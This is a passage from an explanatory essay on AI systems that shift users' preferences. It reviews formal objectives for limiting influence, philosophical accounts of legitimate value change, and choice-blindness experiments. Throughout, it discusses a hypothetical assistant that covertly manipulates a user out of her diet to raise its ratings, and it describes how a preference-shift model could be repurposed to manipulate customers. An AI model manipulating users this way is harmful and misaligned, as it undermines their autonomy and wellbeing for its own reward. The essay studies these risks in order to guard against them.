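In symbols, the system maximises the expected value of Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). This objective accounts for whether Alice would have given up her diet anyway, whereas judging by her initial preferences would not. The assistant also can't benefit by changing the preferences it is judged by, because those are the ones Alice would have had if it had done nothing.

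The person's preferences can still change, though, and the objective then doesn't count the new ones. In the example of clickbait on a news feed, users would never have become disillusioned if the feed had shown ordinary news. The natural-shifts objective therefore scores every item by the tastes of people who still enjoy clickbait, and the highest-scoring policy is to serve clickbait forever to people who have come to dislike it.

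The constrained objective prevents this by ruling out influence altogether. The system maximises real-time reward, which judges each step by the person's preferences at that step, but may use only policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H | inaction).

The person's preferences must be as likely to develop in any given way as they would be without the system. Alice's assistant could still book her a table or find a recipe, provided this didn't affect how her values developed. Taken literally, the condition would rule out most conversations. It also rules out helping someone change for the better.

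### Giving every preference state a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that allows influence when every preference state approves of it. They call it ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". For each preference state θ that the person could reach under some policy, let EU_θ be the total reward a policy is expected to earn by that state's standards. A policy is acceptable only if

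EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

The designer picks an acceptable policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other acceptable policy is better by one state's standards without being worse by another's.

The case of Diana and her AI personal trainer shows how little this may allow. Suppose the trainer nudges her with probability p at each step. With her earlier ratings of nudges (−100 when tired, +100 with energy) and of being left alone (+10 and −100), the expected reward per step is

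- tired Diana: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- energetic Diana: −100(1 − p) + 100p = −100 + 200p.

Tired Diana gets 10 points per step from inaction and less from any nudging. Even a 1% chance of a nudge lowers her score to 8.9. Only a nudge probability of p = 0 therefore passes the rule, although energetic Diana would gain up to 200 points per step from nudges. Inaction always passes, even if it scores badly in some states, because the rule compares it with itself.

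The rule can permit more when preferences conflict less. If the trainer could also play music, which tired Diana rates at +12 and energetic Diana at −90, both would prefer this to being left alone, so the trainer would play music. The rule also fixes a fault in real-time reward, which can favour influencing someone even when they prefer inaction both before and after.

More troublingly, the rule also gives a veto to selves a person could become only through manipulation. Suppose a system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist but doesn't intend to. Bob as he is now would welcome accurate news, but the conspiracy theorist would hate it, so the rule forbids the system from showing it to Bob, even if he never becomes a conspiracy theorist. A system with more ways to change people needs the agreement of more hypothetical selves.

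Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy under each objective for several small examples, four of which appear below. In the news example, inaction means showing ordinary news.

| Objective | Ordinary Bob | Tired Diana | The would-be poet | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Leave alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Ordinary news |
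| Every state has a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Ordinary news |

The last two objectives avoid every clear mistake here, but only because they choose inaction each time. The researchers suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a feed of conspiracy theories, but the lack of an unambiguously good action is a poor reason to abandon a personal trainer that many people would want.

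### Removing the incentive instead of the influence

A designer could instead allow a system to affect people's preferences but give it no reward for doing so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins by dividing the world into two parts. The "delicate" part includes things like a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what the system should aim for and deliberate influence can easily do harm. The system may pursue rewards freely in the other part.

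An action can affect the reward along several causal paths. A soothing message might raise Alice's approval because she enjoys reading it, or because it makes her stop caring about her diet. A path-specific objective counts the first effect and leaves out the second. For each action a, the designer

1. chooses a default action ā,
2. estimates how the delicate part, Z, would develop after ā, and calls this Z_ā,
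3. calculates the reward from a as if Z had developed as Z_ā, and
4. has the system choose the action with the highest result.

In the meal company example, where Z_ā is people's original tastes, persuasion scores 10% and serving people's present wishes scores 70%. The 80 points that persuasion gained by changing people's tastes no longer count, so the assistant serves what they already like.

This differs slightly from the natural-shifts objective, in which the person as they have actually become picks the items and the person they would otherwise have been judges them. In a path-specific objective, the person they would otherwise have been does both.

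Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z_ā.

| Baseline | How the designer estimates people's preferences |
|---|---|
| Policy | Simulate how they would develop under a trusted default system |
| State | Use a rule for how they usually develop |
| Fixed | Assume they stay as they are |

The policy baseline is the most principled but needs a good simulation of both the system and the person. The fixed baseline is the easiest to use and makes sense when preferences change little.

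For example, suppose a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. The long path earns 1 point, and the short path earns 10 if the person is out of the way. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific robot calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a path-specific assistant would not try to talk Alice out of her diet, but would adapt if she gave it up.

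The approach assumes what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that influence nobody is aiming for will probably do no harm. This assumption fails in their simulated recommender, where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. All three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they like, which strengthens those interests whether or not it is rewarded for doing so.

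The simulation also included an older method that kept moving recommenders between groups of users, so that they couldn't benefit from changes they had caused. Drift was smaller at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. It increased as they became more accurate, because in a setting like this one, giving people what they want is enough to change their preferences.

Real assistants may well be unstable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A system would still recommend that content even if radicalising users were not part of its objective.

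Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. The designer needs to know how Alice would respond if she got the soothing message but her values developed as if she hadn't. No experiment can produce that combination, because Alice either gets the message or doesn't. Estimating the effect beyond a single time step therefore requires a simulation or extra assumptions about how causes work.

### Constructive Alignment and its five constraints

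The approaches so far limit influence or remove the reward for it. Kanwal and Tran combine a limit on influence with other conditions in a framework they call Constructive Alignment. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often good, so they want designers to govern it. The system tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, but may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints. The framework also distinguishes what the AI does from how designers present it, because a menu's layout can also change people.

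Four of the constraints have formulas.

- **Inner coherence.** The system must not cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from short-term wants to abstract values. D_coh measures the disagreement between these layers at each time, and the discounted total, Σ γᵗ D_coh, must stay below a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, time T, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. The measure is D_refl(τ; θ_T), where τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's final preference state.
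- **Bounded influence.** The person's average preferences under the system's policy must stay close to their average preferences under a baseline policy. The gap at each time, Δ_t, must not exceed δ_max, and the sum of the gaps must not exceed a budget, B.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences must not be expected to grow.

The fifth, **empowerment under uncertainty**, has been described only in words. The less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

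Reflective endorsement doesn't stop the assistant that soothes Alice until she happily gives up her diet, because final Alice is glad and so her dissatisfaction is zero. Like final reward, the constraint evaluates events using the preferences that the assistant helped to create, so a more thorough manipulation would pass more easily. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment, but this would help only if the period included time before the manipulation took effect.

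Requiring inner coherence doesn't prevent this change either, and may even favour it. Alice used to be torn between her cravings and her commitment to eating well, and the assistant ended that conflict by removing the commitment.

Epistemic integrity and bounded influence are therefore the main safeguards against manipulation. Epistemic integrity forbids the assistant to tell Alice that her diet makes no difference to her health, if that is false. But it may allow true, one-sided messages, such as frequent reminders that stress is bad for her. It also allows the assistant to stay silent about risks that Alice already underestimates, because saying nothing does not make her error grow.

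Bounded influence is the only one of the four that directly limits how much the assistant changes Alice's preferences. One of the two weaknesses in its formula is that it compares averages. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to make Alice care much more or much less about her health, by the same amount. Her average preference on a numerical scale stays the same, so the measured influence is zero. The constrained objective from 2024 would detect this change because it compares the probabilities of every possible course.

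The other weakness is that the budget counts a change again for every day it lasts. Suppose δ_max is 0.5 and the budget for a year is 20. Pushing Alice 0.5 points towards a product for 20 days uses 10, which is within the budget. Helping her to a lasting change of 0.1 points uses 0.1 × 365 = 36.5 over the year, which exceeds it. A budget of this kind could therefore allow a brief manipulation timed for a purchase or an election while ruling out most education.

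Both weaknesses seem fixable. Designers could compare whole distributions, and penalise each new movement away from the baseline instead of every day it lasts. They would still have to choose the limits and decide how to measure the distance between preferences. Kanwal and Tran leave both open and report no experiments. Their framework is best regarded as a list of what a designer would need to specify.

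### Choosing a baseline

All of these proposals except inner coherence and reflective endorsement need a reference point, and the choice of reference point can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Alice's interest in healthy food is 6 out of 10 when she starts using the assistant, and still 6 a year later.

| Baseline | Her interest after a year under the baseline | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
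| Her initial preferences | 6 | None |
| No assistant, but the usual food advertising | 4 | +2 |
| A good human dietitian | 8 | −2 |

The assistant had no influence by the first measure, protected her by the second, and held her back by the third. All three can be correct at once because each measures something different. Kanwal and Tran accept that the baseline should depend on the setting, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. This is sensible, but it means a designer decides what kind of influence is appropriate before measuring any.

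A baseline of random recommendations isn't neutral either, because it can reflect the interests of whoever filled the catalogue. Under the mere exposure rule, in which each item pulls a person's tastes a little towards itself, random items pull them towards the average of the catalogue. If most of the catalogue consists of fast food adverts, Alice's "natural" shift is towards fast food, and a penalty for departing from that shift would discourage the recommender from showing her vegetables.

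For some systems, it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that treating ordinary news as inaction in their example is somewhat arbitrary. An assistant can stay silent, but when a person asks whether their chest pain is serious, silence can't usefully be treated as doing nothing.

### Blocking good change

Any limit on preference change that ignores the difference between good and bad influence will sometimes stop a system from helping people. For example, judging a therapy chatbot by people's natural preferences, meaning those they would have without it, is least helpful to the people who most need therapy. Suppose Charlie has unhealthy ways of thinking. If he would come to question them by himself within a year, the chatbot gets credit for supporting that change. But if he would never question them without help,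 his natural preferences include the unhealthy thoughts, and the chatbot gets credit for encouraging them.

Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Intervening may then be necessary to protect the person's agency.

The drawbacks of caution depend on the system. For a video feed, losing some beneficial influence seems acceptable if it prevents a large shift that nobody requested. For a tutor or a therapist, influence is the reason people use the system. Kanwal and Tran propose that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so that a long-term personal assistant faces more of them than a simple tool. This concentrates effort on the most dangerous systems, but those are also the systems whose influence could benefit people.

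One obvious exception is a change the person asks for. If Alice asks the assistant to help her enjoy vegetables, a strict influence budget would prevent it from helping. But the assistant could easily exploit this exception by persuading her to ask.

### The same model can move people on purpose

A model that predicts how a system will change people can also show a company how to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that their formal framework adds little to this danger. Companies can already train a system to produce a desired change by rewarding it when the change occurs, whereas avoiding unwanted influence is much harder. This argument is convincing for a set of definitions and theorems, but less convincing for a trained model of a company's own users.

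A learned model of how users' preferences change can also be used to manipulate them. In their 2022 experiments, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender on such a model without the penalty, using only simulated users. It changed those users' preferences so much that its recommendations scored −1.24 by their initial preferences. A company could use the same method to test thousands of ways of influencing its customers, and nobody would complain because no customer would have seen them. Setting ν₁ and ν₂ to zero is enough to remove the protection. Replacing the natural preferences with ones that suit advertisers would turn the penalty into a reward for manipulation.

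Giving the model only to independent auditors would reduce this risk. They could use it to test a finished system and report how far it is likely to shift people's preferences. But developers could not then use the model to train the system to avoid those shifts, which was one of the two reasons for building it. A path-specific objective with a fixed baseline needs no model of how people can be moved, because it is calculated as if their preferences did not change. For the same reason, developers cannot use it to detect changes their system causes by accident.

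## Accounts of legitimate and illegitimate value change

Limits on influence can stop a system from changing people, but neither these limits nor preference data can show which changes are worth having. Bob's and Diana's cases have the same numbers, so no rule based on the numbers alone can both protect Bob from conspiracy theories and help Diana become more active.

Adding detail to the model could distinguish these cases, but designers would still have to decide which ways of changing are acceptable. The model could record that Bob's material is false, or that Diana can switch her trainer off. It could even include the full history of each interaction, which can show how Bob changed. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective defined over whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary problem with a fixed reward, but their proof assumes that somebody has already chosen the objective.

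### Approval beforehand

The designer could judge a change by whether the person approved of it beforehand. This works best for problems of self-control. When Alice tells her assistant to refuse fast food, she knows what her cravings are like and has decided in advance how the assistant should treat them. Some gamblers similarly use a "panic button" that locks them out of their betting accounts for a fixed period. *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (Sugden, 2017) cites a news report that this feature was locking about 3,000 accounts a week at a British firm with 2.7 million online users. Someone who presses the button expects to want to gamble later, so that later wish is no reason to unlock the account.

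Earlier approval is a much poorer guide when people can't know what they are accepting or refusing. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes two definitions from the philosopher L. A. Paul. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially revises their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. Becoming a parent can be both. Whether a childless person says they would love or hate a life that revolves around a toddler, they are judging a life they have never experienced, using preferences that parenthood might replace.

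Requiring approval beforehand for every change would therefore confine people to futures they already understand. An earlier refusal still matters, because people have some authority over what others do to them even when they are badly informed. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to operate, however little the patient knows about surgery. So a refusal can be a good reason to leave someone alone even when it isn't good evidence about which life would be better for them.

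### Approval afterwards

The alternative is to ask whether the person is glad of the change once it has happened. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a well-known version of this in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge steers people's choices without removing any options, for example by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. They say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets this as asking whether the person would endorse the nudge afterwards if they had all the evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought.

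The menu is a good case for this test. Many people in the queue already want a long and healthy life but give in to temptation at the counter. If the order of the menu leads them to pick the salad, it helps them get something they wanted all along.

The test fails when the nudge changes what people want. Pettigrew imagines the government nudging a person into adopting a child when they would rather stay child-free. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government has pushed them towards a life they didn't want, knowing that living it would make them want it.

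The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has criticised the same reasoning when people apply it to their own decisions. In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would avoid this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and be glad of her choice, because waiting would have produced a different child, but this future gladness is clearly a bad reason to conceive now.

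Gladness may also fail to favour either option. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this happens with some transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

Adaptive preferences are another reason to distrust later approval. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Preferences are adaptive in this sense when people stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing why. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes people's preferences about work, risk and obedience. A woman whose employer never promotes women may stop wanting a promotion and sincerely say she is content.

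An assistant could cause the same kind of change by shrinking the options Alice believes she has. If it keeps telling her that the cooking class is too far away and the market is too expensive, she may lose interest in both and be satisfied with what remains. Adapting to fewer options isn't always bad, though. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted too, and few of us would want to reverse that. We therefore can't tell whether a change was legitimate just from knowing that someone adapted to fewer options and is content with the result.

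### Whose judgement, and in what context?

Asking people both before and after would deal with the nudge to adopt, because the person objected to it beforehand. But this fails for an unhappy parent Pettigrew describes. The numbers below show how much each person values the two lives.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, afterwards | 4 | 128 |
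| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, afterwards | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so both selves approve of the nudge. But adopting takes them from a life they valued at 120 to one they value at only 12. Pettigrew concludes that they would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

The rule that gives every preference state a veto would permit this nudge, because every state prefers parenthood. Carroll and colleagues consider a policy unambiguously desirable when every state agrees on it, whereas Pettigrew thinks the loss of value can outweigh that agreement. Who is right depends on whether scores from different states are comparable. Pettigrew's conclusion is hard to reject if the parent is truly miserable, but the fall from 120 to 12 means little if they have merely started to score everything more harshly.

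Sugden raises a different problem that arises even when nobody's values change. Sunstein's *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (2017) discusses Thomas, whose view of an operation depends on whether he is thinking about its benefits or its risks. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be happy with his decision whichever way the doctor steers him. Sugden replies that this happiness may not last. If the doctor emphasises the benefits, Thomas agrees to the operation, but shortly before it he might read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. Both judgements are his own, so "as judged by himself" can't settle whether he should decide while thinking about the benefits or the risks.

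Defenders usually appeal to latent preferences, meaning what Thomas would want if he were fully informed and free of psychological error. Sugden objects that psychology gives no reason to believe that people have consistent preferences beneath their biases. This objection is convincing for cases like Thomas's but weaker when people's judgements are the same in every context. Sugden accepts that the criterion causes no difficulty in those cases.

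The problem is worse for an assistant than for a doctor, because the assistant may control the context in which Alice gives her verdict. She may approve of giving up her diet after a soothing conversation and regret it after a medical check-up. If the assistant asks her only after its own conversations, it will get a favourable answer.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a collective of selves at different times, with the present self deciding on behalf of all of them. The value of each possible life is a weighted average of how much each self in that life values it.

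Suppose a person gives their present self three times as much weight as their future self. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, while staying child-free scores 12 because their values wouldn't change. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying child-free scores 120. A nudge is legitimate if the option it promotes has the higher average both before and afterwards, so the government may nudge the happy parent but not the unhappy one. Pettigrew therefore accepts the nudge that made Thaler and Sunstein's test look wrong, though for a different reason.

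The result depends on the weights. Pettigrew argues that people must give some weight to each of their other selves, unless a self has morally abhorrent values. They may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to a future self whom the decision particularly affects. They may give less weight to a future self in whom they don't recognise themselves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew accepts that such duties allow many different weightings. Many people have never decided on weights, and outsiders can only guess them from what people say and have chosen before.

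A more serious problem for AI is that an enthusiastic future self can outweigh the present one. In the happy parent's case, weighting favours adoption whenever the future self has more than a thirtieth of the total weight. Now suppose Alice values keeping her diet at 12 and giving it up at 8, and would still value the diet at 12 if she kept it. With the same three-to-one weights, an assistant could justify getting her to give it up just by making her later self value the new life at more than 24. Weighting makes manipulation harder than it is under final reward, which ignores the present self, but a system can still succeed if it makes people delighted enough. Designers could refuse to count selves produced by manipulation, but they would then need a separate account of manipulation.

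Pettigrew suggests another limit, which depends on who exerts the influence. Suppose a person hasn't set any weights, but would choose ones that favour staying child-free if they thought about it. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the government to nudge them into adopting a child, because a powerful actor would be shaping the goals of the people under its power, which is also why party propaganda in schools is wrong. This reason applies well to a company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day, but much less to a friend who gives the same advice.

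### How the change came about

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann instead argues that legitimacy depends on the process of change, not on whether the resulting values are good. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz.

- **Daniel** finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he comes to love it.
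- **Elsa** joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it.
- **Finley** has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed.

Ammann suggests that **self-determination** matters most, meaning how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen her first few meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to leave. Finley's case is in between. Nobody coerced them, but a system built largely for profit selected what they saw and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

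This account explains why Daniel's and Elsa's cases differ even though they end up with the same taste. But some acceptable changes involve little self-determination. Children don't choose the upbringing that gives them their first values, and Ammann names parenting and education as areas where the account needs more work. An adult might also choose an addiction clinic because it won't let them leave for a month. Alice's case is difficult because she could have stopped the soothing messages whenever she liked, but didn't know they were changing her.

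**The historical condition** addresses this. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) holds that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes two further requirements. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. If Alice had seen a record of the messages while they were still changing her mind, she might have told the assistant to stop. If she would have, her new indifference to the diet isn't autonomous, however happy she is with it now.

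The condition can rule out too much. Someone who dislikes immigrants might slowly grow fond of an immigrant neighbour whom they would have avoided if they had noticed their prejudice weakening. Few of us would call this change illegitimate. Christman later proposed asking instead whether the person would feel alienated from the trait when reflecting on how it arose. This test handles the neighbour case better, but it gives more authority back to the later self, whom the influence may have shaped.

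Thorough conditioning is a harder problem because, as Christman notes, it can make people identify with their new desires even after learning where the desires came from. The requirement about self-reflection is meant to exclude such cases, so its success depends largely on which influences count as inhibiting self-reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that manipulation can taint a person's reflection as much as their everyday choices. Testing that reflection by further reflection raises the same doubt.

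**Responsiveness to reasons** can avoid this regress because it ties legitimacy to something outside the person's own approval. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends such an account, centred on genuine reasons and values. If Alice gives up salads because she learns that the dressing is full of sugar, she is responding to a reason, and she would not have changed if the dressing had been sugar-free. Soothing messages, by contrast, would have influenced her regardless of the facts about her health.

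But many good changes don't begin with reasons. Parents don't usually come to love their children by weighing evidence, and critics worry that such accounts treat the ideal person as a detached calculator. Someone must also decide which reasons are genuine, and a company might be tempted to favour the ones that suit it. Giving people reasons doesn't guarantee fairness either, because a system can present only the true facts that support its side. In the experiments on political persuasion, supplying a lot of information was the most effective strategy.

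**Aspiration**, a concept developed by the philosopher Agnes Callard, is the effort to acquire a value that one doesn't yet fully grasp. Daniel can't yet hear what is good about jazz, so he acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on a partial, anticipatory sense of the value. This is a good answer to the problem of transformative experience, because Daniel's earlier self can have a reason to move towards a life he can't yet fully judge, and can notice along the way whether his hunch was right.

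A change can be legitimate without aspiration, because people also discover things they love by accident. Aspiration also doesn't guarantee that a change is legitimate. Elsa may have joined the cult because she sensed that its members understood something she didn't, a feeling that recruiters deliberately encourage. An assistant that helps Alice learn to cook could support her aspiration, but it could also gradually replace her idea of good cooking with whatever is easiest for it to praise.

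These four accounts differ on Finley, the neighbour and the child, but on all four, the assistant that soothes Alice changes her values illegitimately. She didn't direct the change, she would probably have resisted it, the assistant gave her no reason to think differently about her health, and she wasn't trying to become someone who cared less. A designer can therefore rule out some influence without deciding which account is correct.

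### What counts as manipulation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Many definitions assume that a manipulator wants something, so they are hard to apply to a system that may have no clear intentions. The table lists five elements of these definitions.

| Element | In Alice's case | Does it apply without clear intentions? |
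|---|---|---|
| Covertness | She doesn't notice that the assistant is steering her | Yes, because it depends on what she notices |
| Bypassing reason | Warmth and repetition move her, not facts about her health | Yes, because it depends on how the messages affect her |
| Hidden intent | The assistant comforts her in order to raise its ratings | Not clearly, though the company may have intentions |
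| Incentive | Training rewards the assistant for making her easier to please | Yes, because developers can examine the objective |
| Harm | Her health gets worse | Yes, but someone must choose a standard of harm |

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) builds on the philosopher Robert Noggle's conception of manipulation as covert influence that bypasses reason and undermines autonomy. It adds hidden intent, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and the targeting of individuals, but does not require all of these features. This is useful for AI because an assistant could count as manipulative even if nobody can establish what it intends.

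*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots that adapt to their users, explicitly includes unintentional manipulation in its account of manipulation. This can emerge when a robot models a user and acts on the model. The paper also holds that manipulation isn't inherently unethical, whereas many ethicists, according to the safety report, think it is harmful in itself because it takes away a person's control over what they do. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word. For example, calming a panicking friend with a gentle voice bypasses reason, and we can call this harmless manipulation or not manipulation at all.

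*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes "stealth influence", in which a system uses framing, repetition and apparent care to make a decision feel like the user's own, without saying anything false. Someone who has agreed to a notice saying "this assistant may influence you" will still not recognise the influence when a reply seems kind. The paper therefore argues that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy and that disclosing covert influence is not enough on its own.

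The incentive criterion is easier to check, but it covers too much and too little. An educational system rewarded for teaching people to appreciate poetry has an incentive to change them, and an assistant can talk someone out of a diet without being rewarded for it. Harm, unlike intent, clearly applies to machines, but when Alice no longer cares about her health, we have to decide whether to judge the harm by her old values or her new ones. For an assistant like hers, covertness and bypassing reason are therefore the most useful criteria for judging a particular influence, while incentives help developers predict where such influence will appear.

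### Blocking legitimate change

Ammann's value change problem also includes the danger of preventing legitimate change. According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should avoid both this and causing value change illegitimately. The harm of preventing change is harder to see, because a person who never discovers jazz has apparently lost nothing they wanted. But Ammann argues that a society which stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would be authoritarian, even if it left them content. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their ability to change their minds, because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

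A system can block change in people's values without forbidding anything. Ammann adapts the idea of "value collapse" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people express a value as a simple measure, they focus on what it includes and stop noticing the rest. Grades, for example, draw students' attention away from curiosity and wisdom, which grades measure badly. The students then have fewer experiences that could show them what grades miss.

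AI can strengthen this effect by applying the measure more consistently than a person would. Ammann gives the example of a company that uses AI to screen job applications. A human reader might see an unusual candidate and realise that the company needs something it hadn't thought to ask for. A system that applies the original criteria perfectly would reject the candidate, and the company wouldn't discover that need. Similarly, when George asks his assistant to suggest a new hobby, it chooses from activities that fit the values he already has. He may enjoy all its suggestions but never come across a hobby that would have changed him.

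The same could happen to Alice if her assistant simply records that she values her health. It recommends healthy restaurants, plays down invitations to long dinners and finds articles about nutrition. She never gets the chance to discover that she would care more about those evenings than about a few extra years of life. Her approval doesn't reveal the problem, because she is satisfied both before and afterwards. The historical condition doesn't reveal it either, because it applies to how a desire developed, and Alice never developed the desire for those evenings.

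Friends, schools and bookshops also narrow what people encounter, and nobody can experience everything. Ammann acknowledges that explicit measures have benefits, such as making results comparable, and does not claim that they always narrow people's attention. The concern is greater for an assistant that filters most of what a person reads, buys and plans, because that person has fewer chances to encounter anything else. George's assistant could reduce the risk by sometimes suggesting a hobby that doesn't fit his profile and telling him so. The suggestion would still influence him, but he could see the influence and ignore it.

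## Tests that separate value updating from engineered change

Asking someone whether they are glad their values changed, and why, is the obvious test, but it gives weak evidence that the change was legitimate, because people can give equally good explanations for choices they never made. If Alice says that long dinners with friends matter more to her than a few extra years of life, she may sound as though she has thought it over even if she hasn't.

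### Choice blindness

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair that they found more attractive. For six pairs, they then picked up the photograph and explained their choice. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only about a third of the swaps, even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed odd. For the other swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

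Participants then chose between the same faces again, this time with no swaps. They picked their original choice in 93.3% of the pairs that hadn't been swapped earlier, but in only 56.6% of the pairs that had. Chance decided which pairs the experimenter swapped, so the free-choice artefact doesn't explain this gap.

People usually care more about their moral views than about faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people to rate moral statements on paper. A hidden slip then reversed two of the statements and left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email to fight terrorism now appeared to have agreed that they should. When the researchers asked people to discuss their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view. People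 who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick on 113 voters during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They secretly changed an average of 6.8 of each voter's 12 answers on policy, so that the total favoured the other side. Voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 15.9 mm towards that camp on a 100 mm scale, compared with 1.7 mm among 47 voters whose answers the researchers had not changed.

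The effect of false feedback on voting may depend on the setting. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they didn't notice the alteration. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily.

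Some of these changes last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered two of each participant's political answers in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. Participants accepted about half of the alterations. A week later, 41% and 47% of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original, while 12% and 17% of unaltered answers had moved to the opposite side.

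That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept an alteration when they were already unsure. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the person noticed. On a 100-point scale, the altered answers had moved about 5 points further from the original than unaltered ones after a week in the first experiment, and about 7 points further in the second.

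Strandberg and colleagues also asked half the participants to explain their answers and the other half only to confirm them. Shortly afterwards, accepted alterations had changed the explainers' attitudes by about 10 points more than those of the other group. So asking Alice why she dropped her diet could strengthen the change that the question was meant to check.

These experiments didn't involve AI, but an assistant that keeps the record of a person's past answers could have a similar effect by accident. If it wrongly records that Alice was tired of salads in March and later reminds her of this, she may accept the error and start explaining why she was tired of them. Researchers testing for value change should therefore use the original dated answers, stored where the assistant can't edit them.

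Later approval is weak evidence that a change in values was legitimate, because people are likely to approve either way. Suppose 90% of people who changed for good reasons say they are glad, and so do 85% of people whom a system manipulated. If Alice was equally likely to be in either group, hearing that she is glad raises the probability that she changed for good reasons from 50% to only about 51%. A useful test has to give clearly different results for the two groups.

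### A trial with and without the assistant

Imagine a trial with 200 people who are on a diet because they value their health. Researchers randomly choose 100 of them to use an assistant like Alice's for six months, and the other 100 go without. At the end, 34 of the people who used the assistant say the diet no longer matters to them, compared with 12 of those who went without it.

The assistant therefore caused 22 more people to change than would have changed anyway. With groups of this size, chance could easily shift that figure, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 33. Like any randomised experiment, the trial can't show which people changed because of the assistant.

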